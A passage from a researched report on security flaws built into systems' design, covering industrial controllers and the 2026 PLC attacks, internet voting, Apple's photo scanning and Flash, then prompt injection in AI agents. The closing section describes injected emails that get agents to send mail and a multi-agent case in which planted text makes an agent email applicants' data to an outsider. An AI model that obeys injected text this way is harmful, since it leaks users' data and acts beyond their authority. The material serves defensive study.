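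GE's D20, which cost about $15,000, did worst. Threatpost's *(Not) making the grade* reports that the D20's hardware and firmware were more than two decades old and that it had no security controls. Some of the other controllers were too fragile for even a security scan, so an operator could not safely test them while they were running a plant.

The researchers also added attacks on control systems to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for security testing. They hoped public attack code would force vendors to act, as it had with Firesheep, a 2010 tool that made it easy to hijack other people's web accounts on shared Wi-Fi. Ten years later, SecurityWeek concluded that the tactic had not worked.

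In June 2022, the security firm Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a report on 56 vulnerabilities in devices from ten manufacturers. CISA (2022) lists four categories: insecure engineering protocols, weak cryptography or broken login schemes, insecure firmware updates, and built-in functions that let an attacker run code. According to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*, 38% of the flaws could expose login credentials and 21% allowed an attacker to manipulate firmware.

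Only nine of the 56 vulnerabilities involved protocols with no authentication. Forescout also found many login schemes that vendors had built badly, so a password prompt is weak evidence that a controller is secure. *OT:ICEFALL* later raised the total to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 vendors. Neither project tested a random sample, so the results do not show what share of all controllers have these flaws.

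### Why operators kept the devices

Forescout expected many of the flaws to remain unpatched for a long time because they affect core functions. Replacing the devices is also slow, since a controller can stay in service for decades.

To replace the PLC at the water tank, the utility has to stop the pump, transfer and test the program, and keep staff on site in case something goes wrong. At a refinery, replacing a controller might mean shutting down a process that takes days to restart. If the controller is part of a safety system, the operator may also have to retest and recertify the system, even if the new controller does the same job. If the rest of the plant still uses Modbus, the new controller will probably have to accept Modbus commands too.

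A cheaper option is to "wrap" the old protocol. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes gateways that authenticate and protect traffic between parts of a network while the devices keep using the old protocol. Traffic beyond the gateways remains unprotected.

### Zones and one-way gateways

The usual response has been to isolate the controllers. ICS-CERT (2016), the US government's response team for industrial systems, covers the main methods in a guide first published in 2009. The operator divides the network into zones separated by firewalls. A typical plant has an office zone, a control zone and a buffer between the two, called a demilitarized zone or DMZ. The control system copies figures managers want, such as the town's water use, to a server in the DMZ. Office computers read the figures there, so they don't need to connect to the controllers.

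A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall. A common design has a light source on the plant side, a light sensor on the office side, and an optical fibre between them. Readings can leave the plant, but the gateway has no hardware that could carry a command back. An employee therefore can't accidentally make it two-way by changing a setting, as they could with a firewall.

A one-way gateway, like a key switch set to "run", can force a utility to send someone to a remote site. It also protects only the connection it sits on, so a modem elsewhere in the plant can bypass it.

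### A limit the controller cannot override

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method that assumes an attacker may get past the isolation. A team first identifies the outcomes the organization could least withstand. It then maps the systems involved, works out how an attacker could use them to cause each outcome, and changes the engineering to prevent it. A team that started from a list of software flaws instead could spend months on ones that would never cause serious harm.

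Suppose a pump can raise the pressure in a water main to 12 bar, but the pipe bursts at 10. The PLC normally stops the pump at 6 bar. An attacker who takes over the PLC can remove that limit and burst the pipe. So the utility installs a relief valve that opens at 8 bar. A spring holds the valve shut, with no software or network connection. The pump delivers at most 40 litres per second, and the open valve can release 50 litres per second at 9 bar, so the pressure stops rising before it reaches 10 bar, whatever the PLC does.

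The utility could also install a pump that cannot produce more than 9 bar, so there would be no valve to maintain. Limits on an AI agent's tools work the same way if they hold regardless of the model's output.

Either change prevents only the burst pipe. The attacker can still switch the pump off and leave the town without water, so the utility needs another safeguard, such as a manual switch and someone trained to use it. The relief valve also has to be large enough, and someone has to test it regularly to make sure it hasn't stuck.

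In a 2007 test known as Aurora, Idaho National Laboratory showed that reconnecting a generator to the grid out of step could damage the generator. Years later, Control Global's *The threat to industrial control systems (ICSs) from Physical Persistent Design Features* reported that almost nobody had installed the hardware that prevents this, although it was inexpensive.

### Where isolation failed

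Networks that operators think of as separate are often connected. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed control systems at working sites and found that the most common configuration problem was poor password handling, followed by weak or nonexistent firewall rules and poor network design. A firewall without rules does little to separate networks. Connections between the networks usually have ordinary causes, such as a manager who wants live figures, a vendor who wants remote access for repairs, or a contractor who installs a mobile modem at a pump house without telling anyone.

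Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, showed that even a plant with no internet connection could be vulnerable, because engineers still had to bring in files to do their work. It spread on USB drives and infected the Windows computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. *A Decade After Stuxnet* (Finck, 2023) reports that it manipulated frequency converters and reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. But Stuxnet took unusual skill and resources, and few water utilities face an attacker willing to devote that much to them.

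In January 2024, attackers used the FrostyGoop malware to send Modbus commands to controllers at a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, and hundreds of apartment buildings lost heat in freezing weather. The attackers had first broken into the company's network, which did not adequately isolate the controllers.

Attacks that began in November 2023 targeted devices that were hardly isolated. The group CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign against Unitronics controllers in the United States. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) explains that the targeted devices were accessible from the internet and used default credentials.

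### The attacks of 2026

A larger campaign followed. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies and departments, describes disruptions at government, water and energy facilities since at least March 2026. The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers on the internet. The advisory traces some of the attackers' network addresses back to January 2025.

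At one site, the attackers kept the part of the program that ran the equipment but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. A plant that relied on the PLC's program for safety would have lost that protection, but a spring-loaded valve would still have opened.

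Another wave of attacks hit water utilities in late July. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported attacks within days. The attackers changed controllers' network addresses and turned on password protection, which locked out the operators. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. The damage depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

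The attacks affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. Officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, although CISA said some utilities issued boil-water notices and had to operate manually for a sustained period. One attack took the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, offline, as ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reports. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The attackers most often targeted PLCs connected directly to cellular modems.

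In August, the US National Security Agency's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that passed for legitimate monitoring tools. The agency and its partners assessed that the attackers were exploring their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. Controllers used to have some protection because few attackers understood them. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, said in Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) that the barrier to attacks "used to be expertise" and is now time.

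The agencies' main advice was to take controllers off the public internet, and they were still giving it in late November, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026). They also recommended turning controllers' key switches to "run", but the FBI advises operators to check the program first because the switch would also lock in any changes an attacker had already made.

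These attacks give Brodsky and Langill some support, since a properly configured firewall would have stopped most of them. But they also show that a utility relying on isolation has to find and protect every connection, including those a contractor installed without its knowledge, because a single exposed modem can give an attacker full control of the PLC behind it. The reported cases also make isolation look somewhat more effective than it is. Exposed controllers are the easiest to find and attack, while an intrusion into a well-isolated plant may go unnoticed because few plants monitor their control networks closely.

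### Counting exposed devices

Researchers count exposed devices by sending requests to addresses across the internet and recording which ones answer in an industrial protocol. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts (machines with an internet address) in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. The count excludes hosts that were probably not real industrial devices. More than 40,000 of the exposed hosts were in the United States. About 70% worldwide were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered owner of an address is usually the telecom company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump may have no way to tell the utility.

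Other counts are very different:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, early 2026 | Hosts running industrial services and tools worldwide | about 134,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025 | Exposed industrial devices | nearly 70,000 |
| Comparitech | Likely real Modbus devices worldwide | 179 |
| Cheek, August 2026 | Modbus responses in Britain | 427 |
| Cheek, August 2026 | Modbus devices in Britain matched by product name | 4 |

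The second figure comes from Rodda and Mavroudis's *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025). The last two come from Cheek's *427 or 4 Devices?* (2026), which shows how much the answer depends on the query. A Modbus device can respond to a request without giving its make or model, so a search for anything that uses Modbus will find it but a search for particular products will miss it.

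Scans also pick up honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Cheek excluded 45% of the initial British results because they were decoys or otherwise outside the population being measured. That left 564 hosts, of which 26 were controllers, 273 were building automation systems and 110 were cellular routers. Only 11 could be traced to a named organization.

These figures don't measure how many plants an attacker could disrupt, because they include systems that only control a building's heating and miss controllers whose mobile connection was down during the scan. Trends measured with one consistent method are more useful, and they are discouraging. Censys found a slight rise over two years, and *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) found little change during 2025 in scans by the security firm Bitsight.

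### Protocols that check the sender

Controllers can check who sent a command. DNP3, a protocol common at electric and water utilities, has an optional authentication feature. When a controller receives an important command, it can reply with a random number. The control room combines that number with a secret key and sends back the result. The controller does the same calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. An attacker without the key can't produce the right result, and replaying an old one fails because the number changes each time. OPC UA, a newer protocol, identifies programs by digital certificates and can sign and encrypt their messages.

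Authenticating commands stops controllers from accepting them from strangers, and the plant keeps its existing functions. It would probably have stopped attackers from reprogramming controllers from rented servers in 2026, provided the controllers rejected all unauthenticated commands. It would not have stopped Stuxnet, which worked through the engineers' own computers, because even a controller with perfect authentication will carry out a harmful command from a trusted machine. The relief valve therefore remains useful.

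CISA said in guidance quoted by MeriTalk that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades. It interviewed owners and operators to find out why so few use them, for a February 2026 study summarized in WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Cost and fear of downtime were among the main barriers. Someone has to install keys or certificates on every device and renew them, and an expired certificate could cut the control room off from a pump just as an attacker could. An operator who has had several outages but no attacks may reasonably worry more about expired certificates than about attackers.

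US agencies have begun to urge buyers to ask for more secure products. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) advises operators on what to consider when choosing industrial equipment, and CISA (2026) announced a guide to applying "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. Authentication is cheapest to add when a plant is being built or is replacing its controllers anyway. A utility that installs a controller without it in 2026 may still have to isolate that device in the 2040s.

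## Internet voting, phone scanning and Flash: when deployment stopped

Processors, email, macros and industrial controllers all stayed in use after experts found a flaw in their design, but organizations do sometimes stop. In 2004 the Pentagon cancelled an internet voting system months before a presidential election. Apple dropped a plan to scan photos on its customers' phones in 2022, and Adobe retired its Flash Player at the end of 2020.

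### The Pentagon's plan for online votes

Americans abroad usually vote by post, which can be slow and unreliable. In 2000 the Defense Department ran a small online voting pilot that cost $6.2 million and collected 84 votes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Internet voting project cost Pentagon $73,809 per vote*. Congress still ordered a larger trial, which became the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE). The $22 million system was meant to let voters from 50 counties in seven states vote from any Windows computer with an internet connection. The department expected up to 100,000 votes in 2004 and hoped eventually to serve about six million people.

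It also invited ten outside experts to review the security. That January, four of them published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004). They wrote that the weaknesses "cannot be fixed by design changes or bug fixes to SERVE" because they lay in the internet and the personal computer.

One weakness was the voter's own computer, which election officials do not control. SERVE encrypted each ballot for its journey, but malicious software on the computer could interfere before that happened. Another attack used a fake website. Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2004), in *Analyzing Internet voting security*, describe how it would work:

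1. The attacker gets between the voter and SERVE, using a valid security certificate. The voter's browser checks that the certificate is valid, but not that it belongs to SERVE.
2. The voter fills in the ballot, and the attacker reads it.
3. If the attacker likes the vote, the voter goes on to the real site.
4. If not, the attacker imitates the rest of the session. The voter believes the vote has gone through, but SERVE never receives it.

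A single attacker in another country could steal tens of thousands of votes cast over the internet, whereas someone stealing paper ballots has to handle each one.

The four reviewers examined many variations on SERVE and could not recommend any of them. They suggested starting again with supervised voting kiosks that avoided both the internet and unsecured PCs, but soldiers would have to reach a kiosk to vote. They thought a wholesale redesign of the internet and home computers might remove the flaw, so they did not call it unfixable in principle. They advised the Pentagon to shut SERVE down until such a redesign happened.

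Critics of the internet voting system admitted that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack. They also opposed a trial, because an attack might go undetected and people would take the apparent lack of trouble as proof that the system was safe. The warning is reasonable, but it means that any number of elections with no detected attack would be weak evidence against their view. To answer their objection, a voting system would have to produce evidence that its result was correct, which later designs tried to do.

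### The cancellation

The Pentagon at first stood by SERVE. "We feel it's right on, at this point," a spokesman said, in press coverage reprinted on the mailing list Politech. But on January 30, ten days after The New York Times received the findings, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE for the general election. According to Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004), the cancellation memo cited "the inability to ensure the legitimacy of votes that would be cast".

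An internal Department of Defense report, *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, gives a different reason for the decision. It says Wolfowitz acted because the public criticism could undermine confidence in the system. The two reasons are compatible, since votes must be counted correctly and the losing side must also trust the result. But the report also shows that the reviewers had not reached a joint conclusion. Four of the ten had made their criticism public after two meetings, and the department stopped the independent testing before it was complete.

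Stopping was fairly easy because only about 400 people had asked the department to tell them when the system opened, and they could still vote by post. Government Executive's *Pentagon scraps plan for online voting in 2004 elections* (2004) reports that Wolfowitz also left open a return to online voting if the Pentagon could ensure the integrity of the results. By 2006, the same four experts were warning about security and identity theft risks in another Pentagon voting system (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, *Internet Voting Revisited*, 2006).

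### Why a vote is harder to protect than a payment

Jefferson (2014) argues in *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can't I Vote Online?* that online banking is not especially safe. Banks and merchants lose billions of dollars a year to online fraud, but they can usually find the false payment, reverse it, and spread the loss across their customers.

Suppose candidate A wins an election by 50,100 votes to 49,900, but malicious software switched 150 of those votes from B to A. Without the software, B would have won by 100. The switched votes are 1.5 in every thousand, and according to Jefferson, merchants routinely cope with a higher rate of loss.

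Suppose investigators discover the software on 2,000 voters' computers. At a bank, they could compare its records with each customer's, but they cannot pull out the 2,000 ballots because the voting system deliberately destroyed the link between voter and vote. Asking the voters won't settle it either, because nobody is allowed to have proof of how they voted. A voter with proof could sell the vote or give in to threats from an employer or spouse. The investigators know that the result may be wrong, but they can correct it only by holding the election again.

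Jefferson describes one remedy that would solve most of the security problems, though not the privacy ones. Voters would also mail in a signed paper copy of the ballot, and officials would audit the electronic votes against the paper. But having to mail a paper copy removes most of the reason for voting online instead of by post.

### Ballots that voters can check

In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended against returning marked ballots over the internet. *Appel declaration in Harley v Kosinski 2020* quotes the committee's finding that "no known technology guarantees the secrecy, security, and verifiability" of such a ballot. The committee left room to change its recommendation if someone developed very robust guarantees.

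The main candidate is end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets voters and outsiders check the result. Kiniry and Zimmerman, in *An open engine for checking ballots*, explain how this works in VoteSecure, software they developed for the Mobile Voting Foundation. Before casting a ballot, the voter can use a second device to check that the encrypted ballot contains the right choices. Afterwards, the voter can use a tracking code to find the same encrypted ballot in a public record. After processing the ballots, the system publishes mathematical evidence that nobody added, removed or changed any along the way.

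Jefferson and Simons were among 21 computer scientists who rejected this approach in the CITP Blog post *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026). They expect few voters to do the check. If software alters 1,000 of 100,000 votes and 3% of voters check, about 30 people will notice. Those voters can refuse to cast the altered ballot, but the other 970 votes are still wrong. Officials have no proof that the 30 complaints are true, and they cannot distinguish them from false ones made to discredit the election.

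Making the check more convincing to voters can also make it more convincing to someone who wants to buy their votes. The 21 scientists say this leaves VoteSecure open to automated vote buying. Some designs avoid the problem by letting voters check only ballots that they then discard, but many voters would find that baffling.

Kiniry and Zimmerman accept part of the criticism, agreeing that the checks protect an election only if voters perform them. They leave it to whoever builds a complete voting system to plan for infected devices and decide what happens after a failed check. They have corrected three problems that independent researchers found. No public election has used VoteSecure. They mainly argue that governments already use remote voting, so its most sensitive parts should at least be open to inspection.

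That is a good argument for replacing a worse online system with VoteSecure, but a weaker one for moving voters from paper, because the software can reveal that something went wrong without giving officials a way to fix it.

### Where online voting continued

Some states still let military and overseas voters return marked ballots by email, fax or an online system, despite the cancellation of SERVE. An emailed ballot has none of VoteSecure's checks, and malicious software on the sender's computer could alter it too. In February 2026, Coles, of the advocacy group Verified Voting, testified against a Maryland bill to allow electronic ballot return.

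Estonia has gone much further. It has offered online voting since 2005, and 312,181 people, 51.2% of voters, used it in the 2023 parliamentary election, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). Voters have 15 minutes to check with a separate app that their vote arrived and is correct. One of the 21 scientists, replying to a reader, noted that Estonia's system relies on national identity cards, which the US does not have, and is still vulnerable to attacks on voters' devices.

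In October 2026, Estonia's electoral committee decided to allow voting by phone as well, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision a month later. The state would have had to distribute the app through Google's and Apple's stores, under terms that Estonian law does not govern, as Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia's 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026) explains. The court could not rule out that a store would alter the app, and it held that such a risk can damage trust even if nothing happens, according to InternetUA's *Суд в Естонії заборонив голосувати зі смартфонів на майбутніх парламентських виборах* (2026). The court also expected phone voting to do little for turnout. Estonians can still vote online by computer.

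In early 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new online voting system and invited hackers to attack it. Researchers found a significant flaw. The Swiss Federal Chancellery said in its *Media releases* that the flaw did not affect the older system, which four cantons were using, but Swiss Post's system was still unavailable for the vote that May. The government dropped its plan to make online voting a regular service and tightened the rules. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023 with a limited part of the electorate.

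The next serious failure came in March 2026, when the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes. No attacker was involved. Officials had three USB sticks with the correct code, but none of them worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The canton said the fault lay in its own access to the ballot box, not in Swiss Post's system. Wherever the fault lay, the encryption that kept the votes secret also prevented the canton from counting them. At least one voter who asked for another way to vote learned that it was too late.

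Basel-Stadt suspended its trials, but other cantons are expanding theirs. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that five offered online voting on November 29, 2026, and that Graubünden plans to offer it to about 66% of its voters from February 2027. Geneva's parliament has approved a return to online voting in June 2027, according to ICTjournal's *Genève prépare le retour du vote électronique avec la solution de La Poste* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Swiss Post's latest public hacking test found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue. Such a test can find mistakes in Swiss Post's software but cannot secure voters' own computers.

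### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the US would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of images that child-protection organizations had identified. Cryptography would hide the results until an account had about 30 matches. An Apple employee would then look at the matching images and, if they showed abuse, report the account.

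Within weeks, programmers extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's operating system and made different images that produced the same fingerprint. Better software might have reduced that problem. The more basic objection was that the phone compares only fingerprints, not what the pictures show. A government that could add fingerprints to the list could search for a banned leaflet or a photo of a protest, and the phone's owner would not be able to tell.

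Fourteen security researchers made this case in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Four of them, Bellovin, Rivest, Schneier and Teague, also signed the 2026 statement on internet voting. Apple had promised to refuse government demands and to use only fingerprints that organizations in at least two countries had supplied. Both mitigations depended on Apple's ability to keep refusing. The researchers could not prove that a government would force Apple to give in, so their argument was partly a prediction about politics.

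Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, researchers and others, and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple's privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, largely adopted the argument of the plan's critics. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance.

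No customer lost a feature, because Apple had never released the scanner. But the Heat Initiative wanted Apple to detect images of child sexual abuse, and in 2024 survivors sued the company for failing to do so.

### Flash: retired after the web had replaced it

Flash Player was a browser plug-in that ran animations, games and video. Experts mostly criticized its security record and did not prove it was unfixable. Adobe kept patching bugs as attackers found them. In *Thoughts on Flash* (2010), Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, gave several reasons for keeping Flash off the iPhone, including security, battery life and Adobe's control over the technology. In July 2015, files stolen from the surveillance company Hacking Team revealed more previously unknown flaws in Flash, and Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, called on Adobe to set a date for ending it.

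Adobe could not simply cancel Flash as the Pentagon had cancelled SERVE, because much of the web's video and games already needed it. Neither SERVE nor Apple's scanner had gone into use. Browser makers therefore began by restricting Flash, for example by making users click before Flash content would run. Websites rebuilt their pages with HTML5 and other open standards, which let browsers play video and run games without a plug-in. According to Google, the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017.

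Adobe announced the end of Flash in July 2017, when most users no longer needed it on a typical day. It said it was doing so because open standards had matured, and it gave the remaining websites more than three years to switch. Support ended on December 31, 2020, and Adobe's player blocked Flash content from January 12, 2021. Many old games and animations had no replacement, so the Internet Archive now runs some of them in Ruffle, a program that imitates Flash Player.

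## Prompt injection: do language models have the same kind of flaw?

A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's text, and developers of AI agents have no replacement for language models, whereas websites had one for Flash. Whether that makes prompt injection unfixable depends on the agent's job. Some agents can work within limits that no injected instruction can break, while others are meant to act on whatever strangers send them.

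### How instructions and content become one sequence

Suppose Pat at the shop asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, Pat's request and the messages into a single text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If the new tokens spell out a tool call, such as a command to send an email, the software carries it out.

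Developers use special markers to show where the user's turn, the model's own turn and a tool's output begin and end, and they train models to give a tool's output less authority than the user's words. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only from examples. Language models have no equivalent of a parameterized query, which keeps commands and data apart, because, as David C writes, inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

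Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far models rely on the markers. They placed identical passages of web text inside different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the surrounding marker from the model's internal numbers. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. Writing style alone produced almost the same internal signal as the correct markers. The probe gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own when the markers were correct, 83% when they were all removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's text.

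Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Models seem to treat a stranger's text as having the user's authority largely because it sounds like the user.

### A model with labelled tokens

If the problem is that the tokens carry no label, developers could add one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how text enters the model. In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts out as the same list of numbers wherever it appears. In *ASIDE*, the software rotates the numbers for any token that belongs to data in pairs, so that 3 and 1 become −1 and 3. The word "send" in an email then starts out as different numbers from "send" in Pat's request, and the person who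 wrote the email cannot change which version the software uses.

The change helped, but attacks still worked. Across six fairly small open models, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one. Zverev and colleagues did not train the models to resist attacks, so a developer who combined the change with such training might get better results.

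In this report's terms, however, the label is a mitigation. It reliably shows where a token came from, but unlike a database handling a parameterized query, the model has to learn not to act on tokens labelled as data, and an adaptive attacker can look for text that gets around what it learned.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the term, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had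 no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user has to supply one for the debugging output. The user has none for the billing file, so the trick fails, but the compiler can still do everything it is supposed to do. An ordinary confused deputy can therefore be fixed.

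Pat's assistant is in a similar position, because it has Pat's authority to send email while it reads messages from strangers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can rewrite a compiler so that it always specifies whose authority it is using, but a model's action depends on the whole sequence of tokens, including the stranger's message, so there is no particular line of code to rewrite.

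Even if nobody can stop a model from being confused by injected instructions, the organization using it can still limit what it is allowed to do. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from Pat's account, so once the assistant has read a stranger's message, it shouldn't be able to either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the aim more strictly. After an agent has read untrusted content, it should be impossible for that content to trigger any action with harmful consequences, including indirect ones such as a data leak through a link in the agent's answer.

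The rule works no matter how cleverly the attacker writes, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. But it also makes the assistant less useful, because Dana, at the supplier, is an outsider too, and Pat might well want the assistant to answer Dana's question about a delivery.

### Two situations that look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data cannot solve the whole problem, because a useful agent often has to act on what it reads. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is fake, the email can be an attack even without a hidden command, but an agent that ignored every such statement would reject genuine requests.

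Their proof compares two situations:

1. In the first, the department head did approve the refund, so paying it is right.
2. In the second, an attacker has sent an identical email. Nobody approved anything, so paying is wrong.
3. The agent makes whatever checks it can, and they give the same results both times. Everything it has to go on, including its memory and the history of the conversation, is now identical in the two situations.
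4. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, *p*, in both.
5. It falls for the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. If *p* is 0.2, the agent pays 20 out of 100 forged requests and refuses 80 out of 100 genuine ones. Making the model more cautious lowers the first number but raises the second by the same amount, so training can't lower both.

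However, one error may do much more harm than the other. If an office receives a thousand genuine requests for every forged one, and each is for $50, it can sensibly pay them all. If one forged request could empty the company's account, the office should refuse them all or have a person decide.

The proof depends on the third step, that no check distinguishes the two situations. If the department head signs approvals digitally, or the agent can confirm them in the expenses system or with the department head, the agent can tell the situations apart and get both right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They expect pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, since an attacker can invent endless claims and any one method of checking covers only some of them. That seems likely, but it is a forecast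 about how people will build agents, and an operator can affect the outcome by deciding which claims an agent may act on without a check.

The proof isn't specific to language models. A human clerk with the same email and records would face the same trade-off.

### What a persistent attacker achieved

Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, the argument doesn't show how often errors happen, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran an experiment. They gave an email assistant a tool for sending mail and a user instruction that did not authorize sending any. A second model wrote emails intended to make the assistant send something anyway. For each scenario, this model could make three series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each one.

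The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails, which the attacker had developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Detection did not look like a promising alternative. On a separate set of 8,400 emails, two filters designed to catch prompt injection distinguished emails that claimed false authority from neutral ones about as well as guessing would.

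The test favored the attacker, which could read the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant to send mail without asking the user when it judged this appropriate. More importantly, the two situations in the proof are indistinguishable, but those in the test could be told apart because the user's real instruction reached the assistant separately from the emails. Ordinary software could therefore have established that the user hadn't authorized sending and withheld the tool. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a model's judgment to protect a tool, but much weaker evidence that no design could do better.

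### Planning before reading

An agent can avoid relying on that judgment by choosing its actions before it reads anything untrusted. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models. A planner receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program that an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot use tools.

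Suppose Pat asks the assistant to copy the total from Dana's latest invoice into a spreadsheet. The planner might write:

```
message = latest_email("dana@supplier.example")
total = quarantined_model("What is the invoice total?", message)
add_row("Invoices", total)
```

If the email contains an instruction to forward Pat's mail to someone else, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for forwarding mail. The planner never receives the email, and the program has no line that forwards mail, but the attacker can still make `total` wrong.

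A wrong value can do serious damage if the program then uses it to pay the invoice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models does not by itself protect the data that passes between them. CaMeL therefore adds a version of Hardy's capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and that the interpreter checks this record against a set of rules before every tool call. A rule could block any payment to an account number that came from an email. Somebody has to write these rules, and a rule that is too strict will block legitimate work.

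CaMeL also makes agents less capable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 tasks that required several agents to work together. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. The loss may shrink further as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

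Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee holds for a single agent but not for a team of agents. In their demonstration, three agents each followed CaMeL's rules. One looked up job applicants in a database, a coordinator had the results summarized, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the coordinator's message as a request from its own user, so an instruction planted in the database reached that agent's planner as trusted text. The planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

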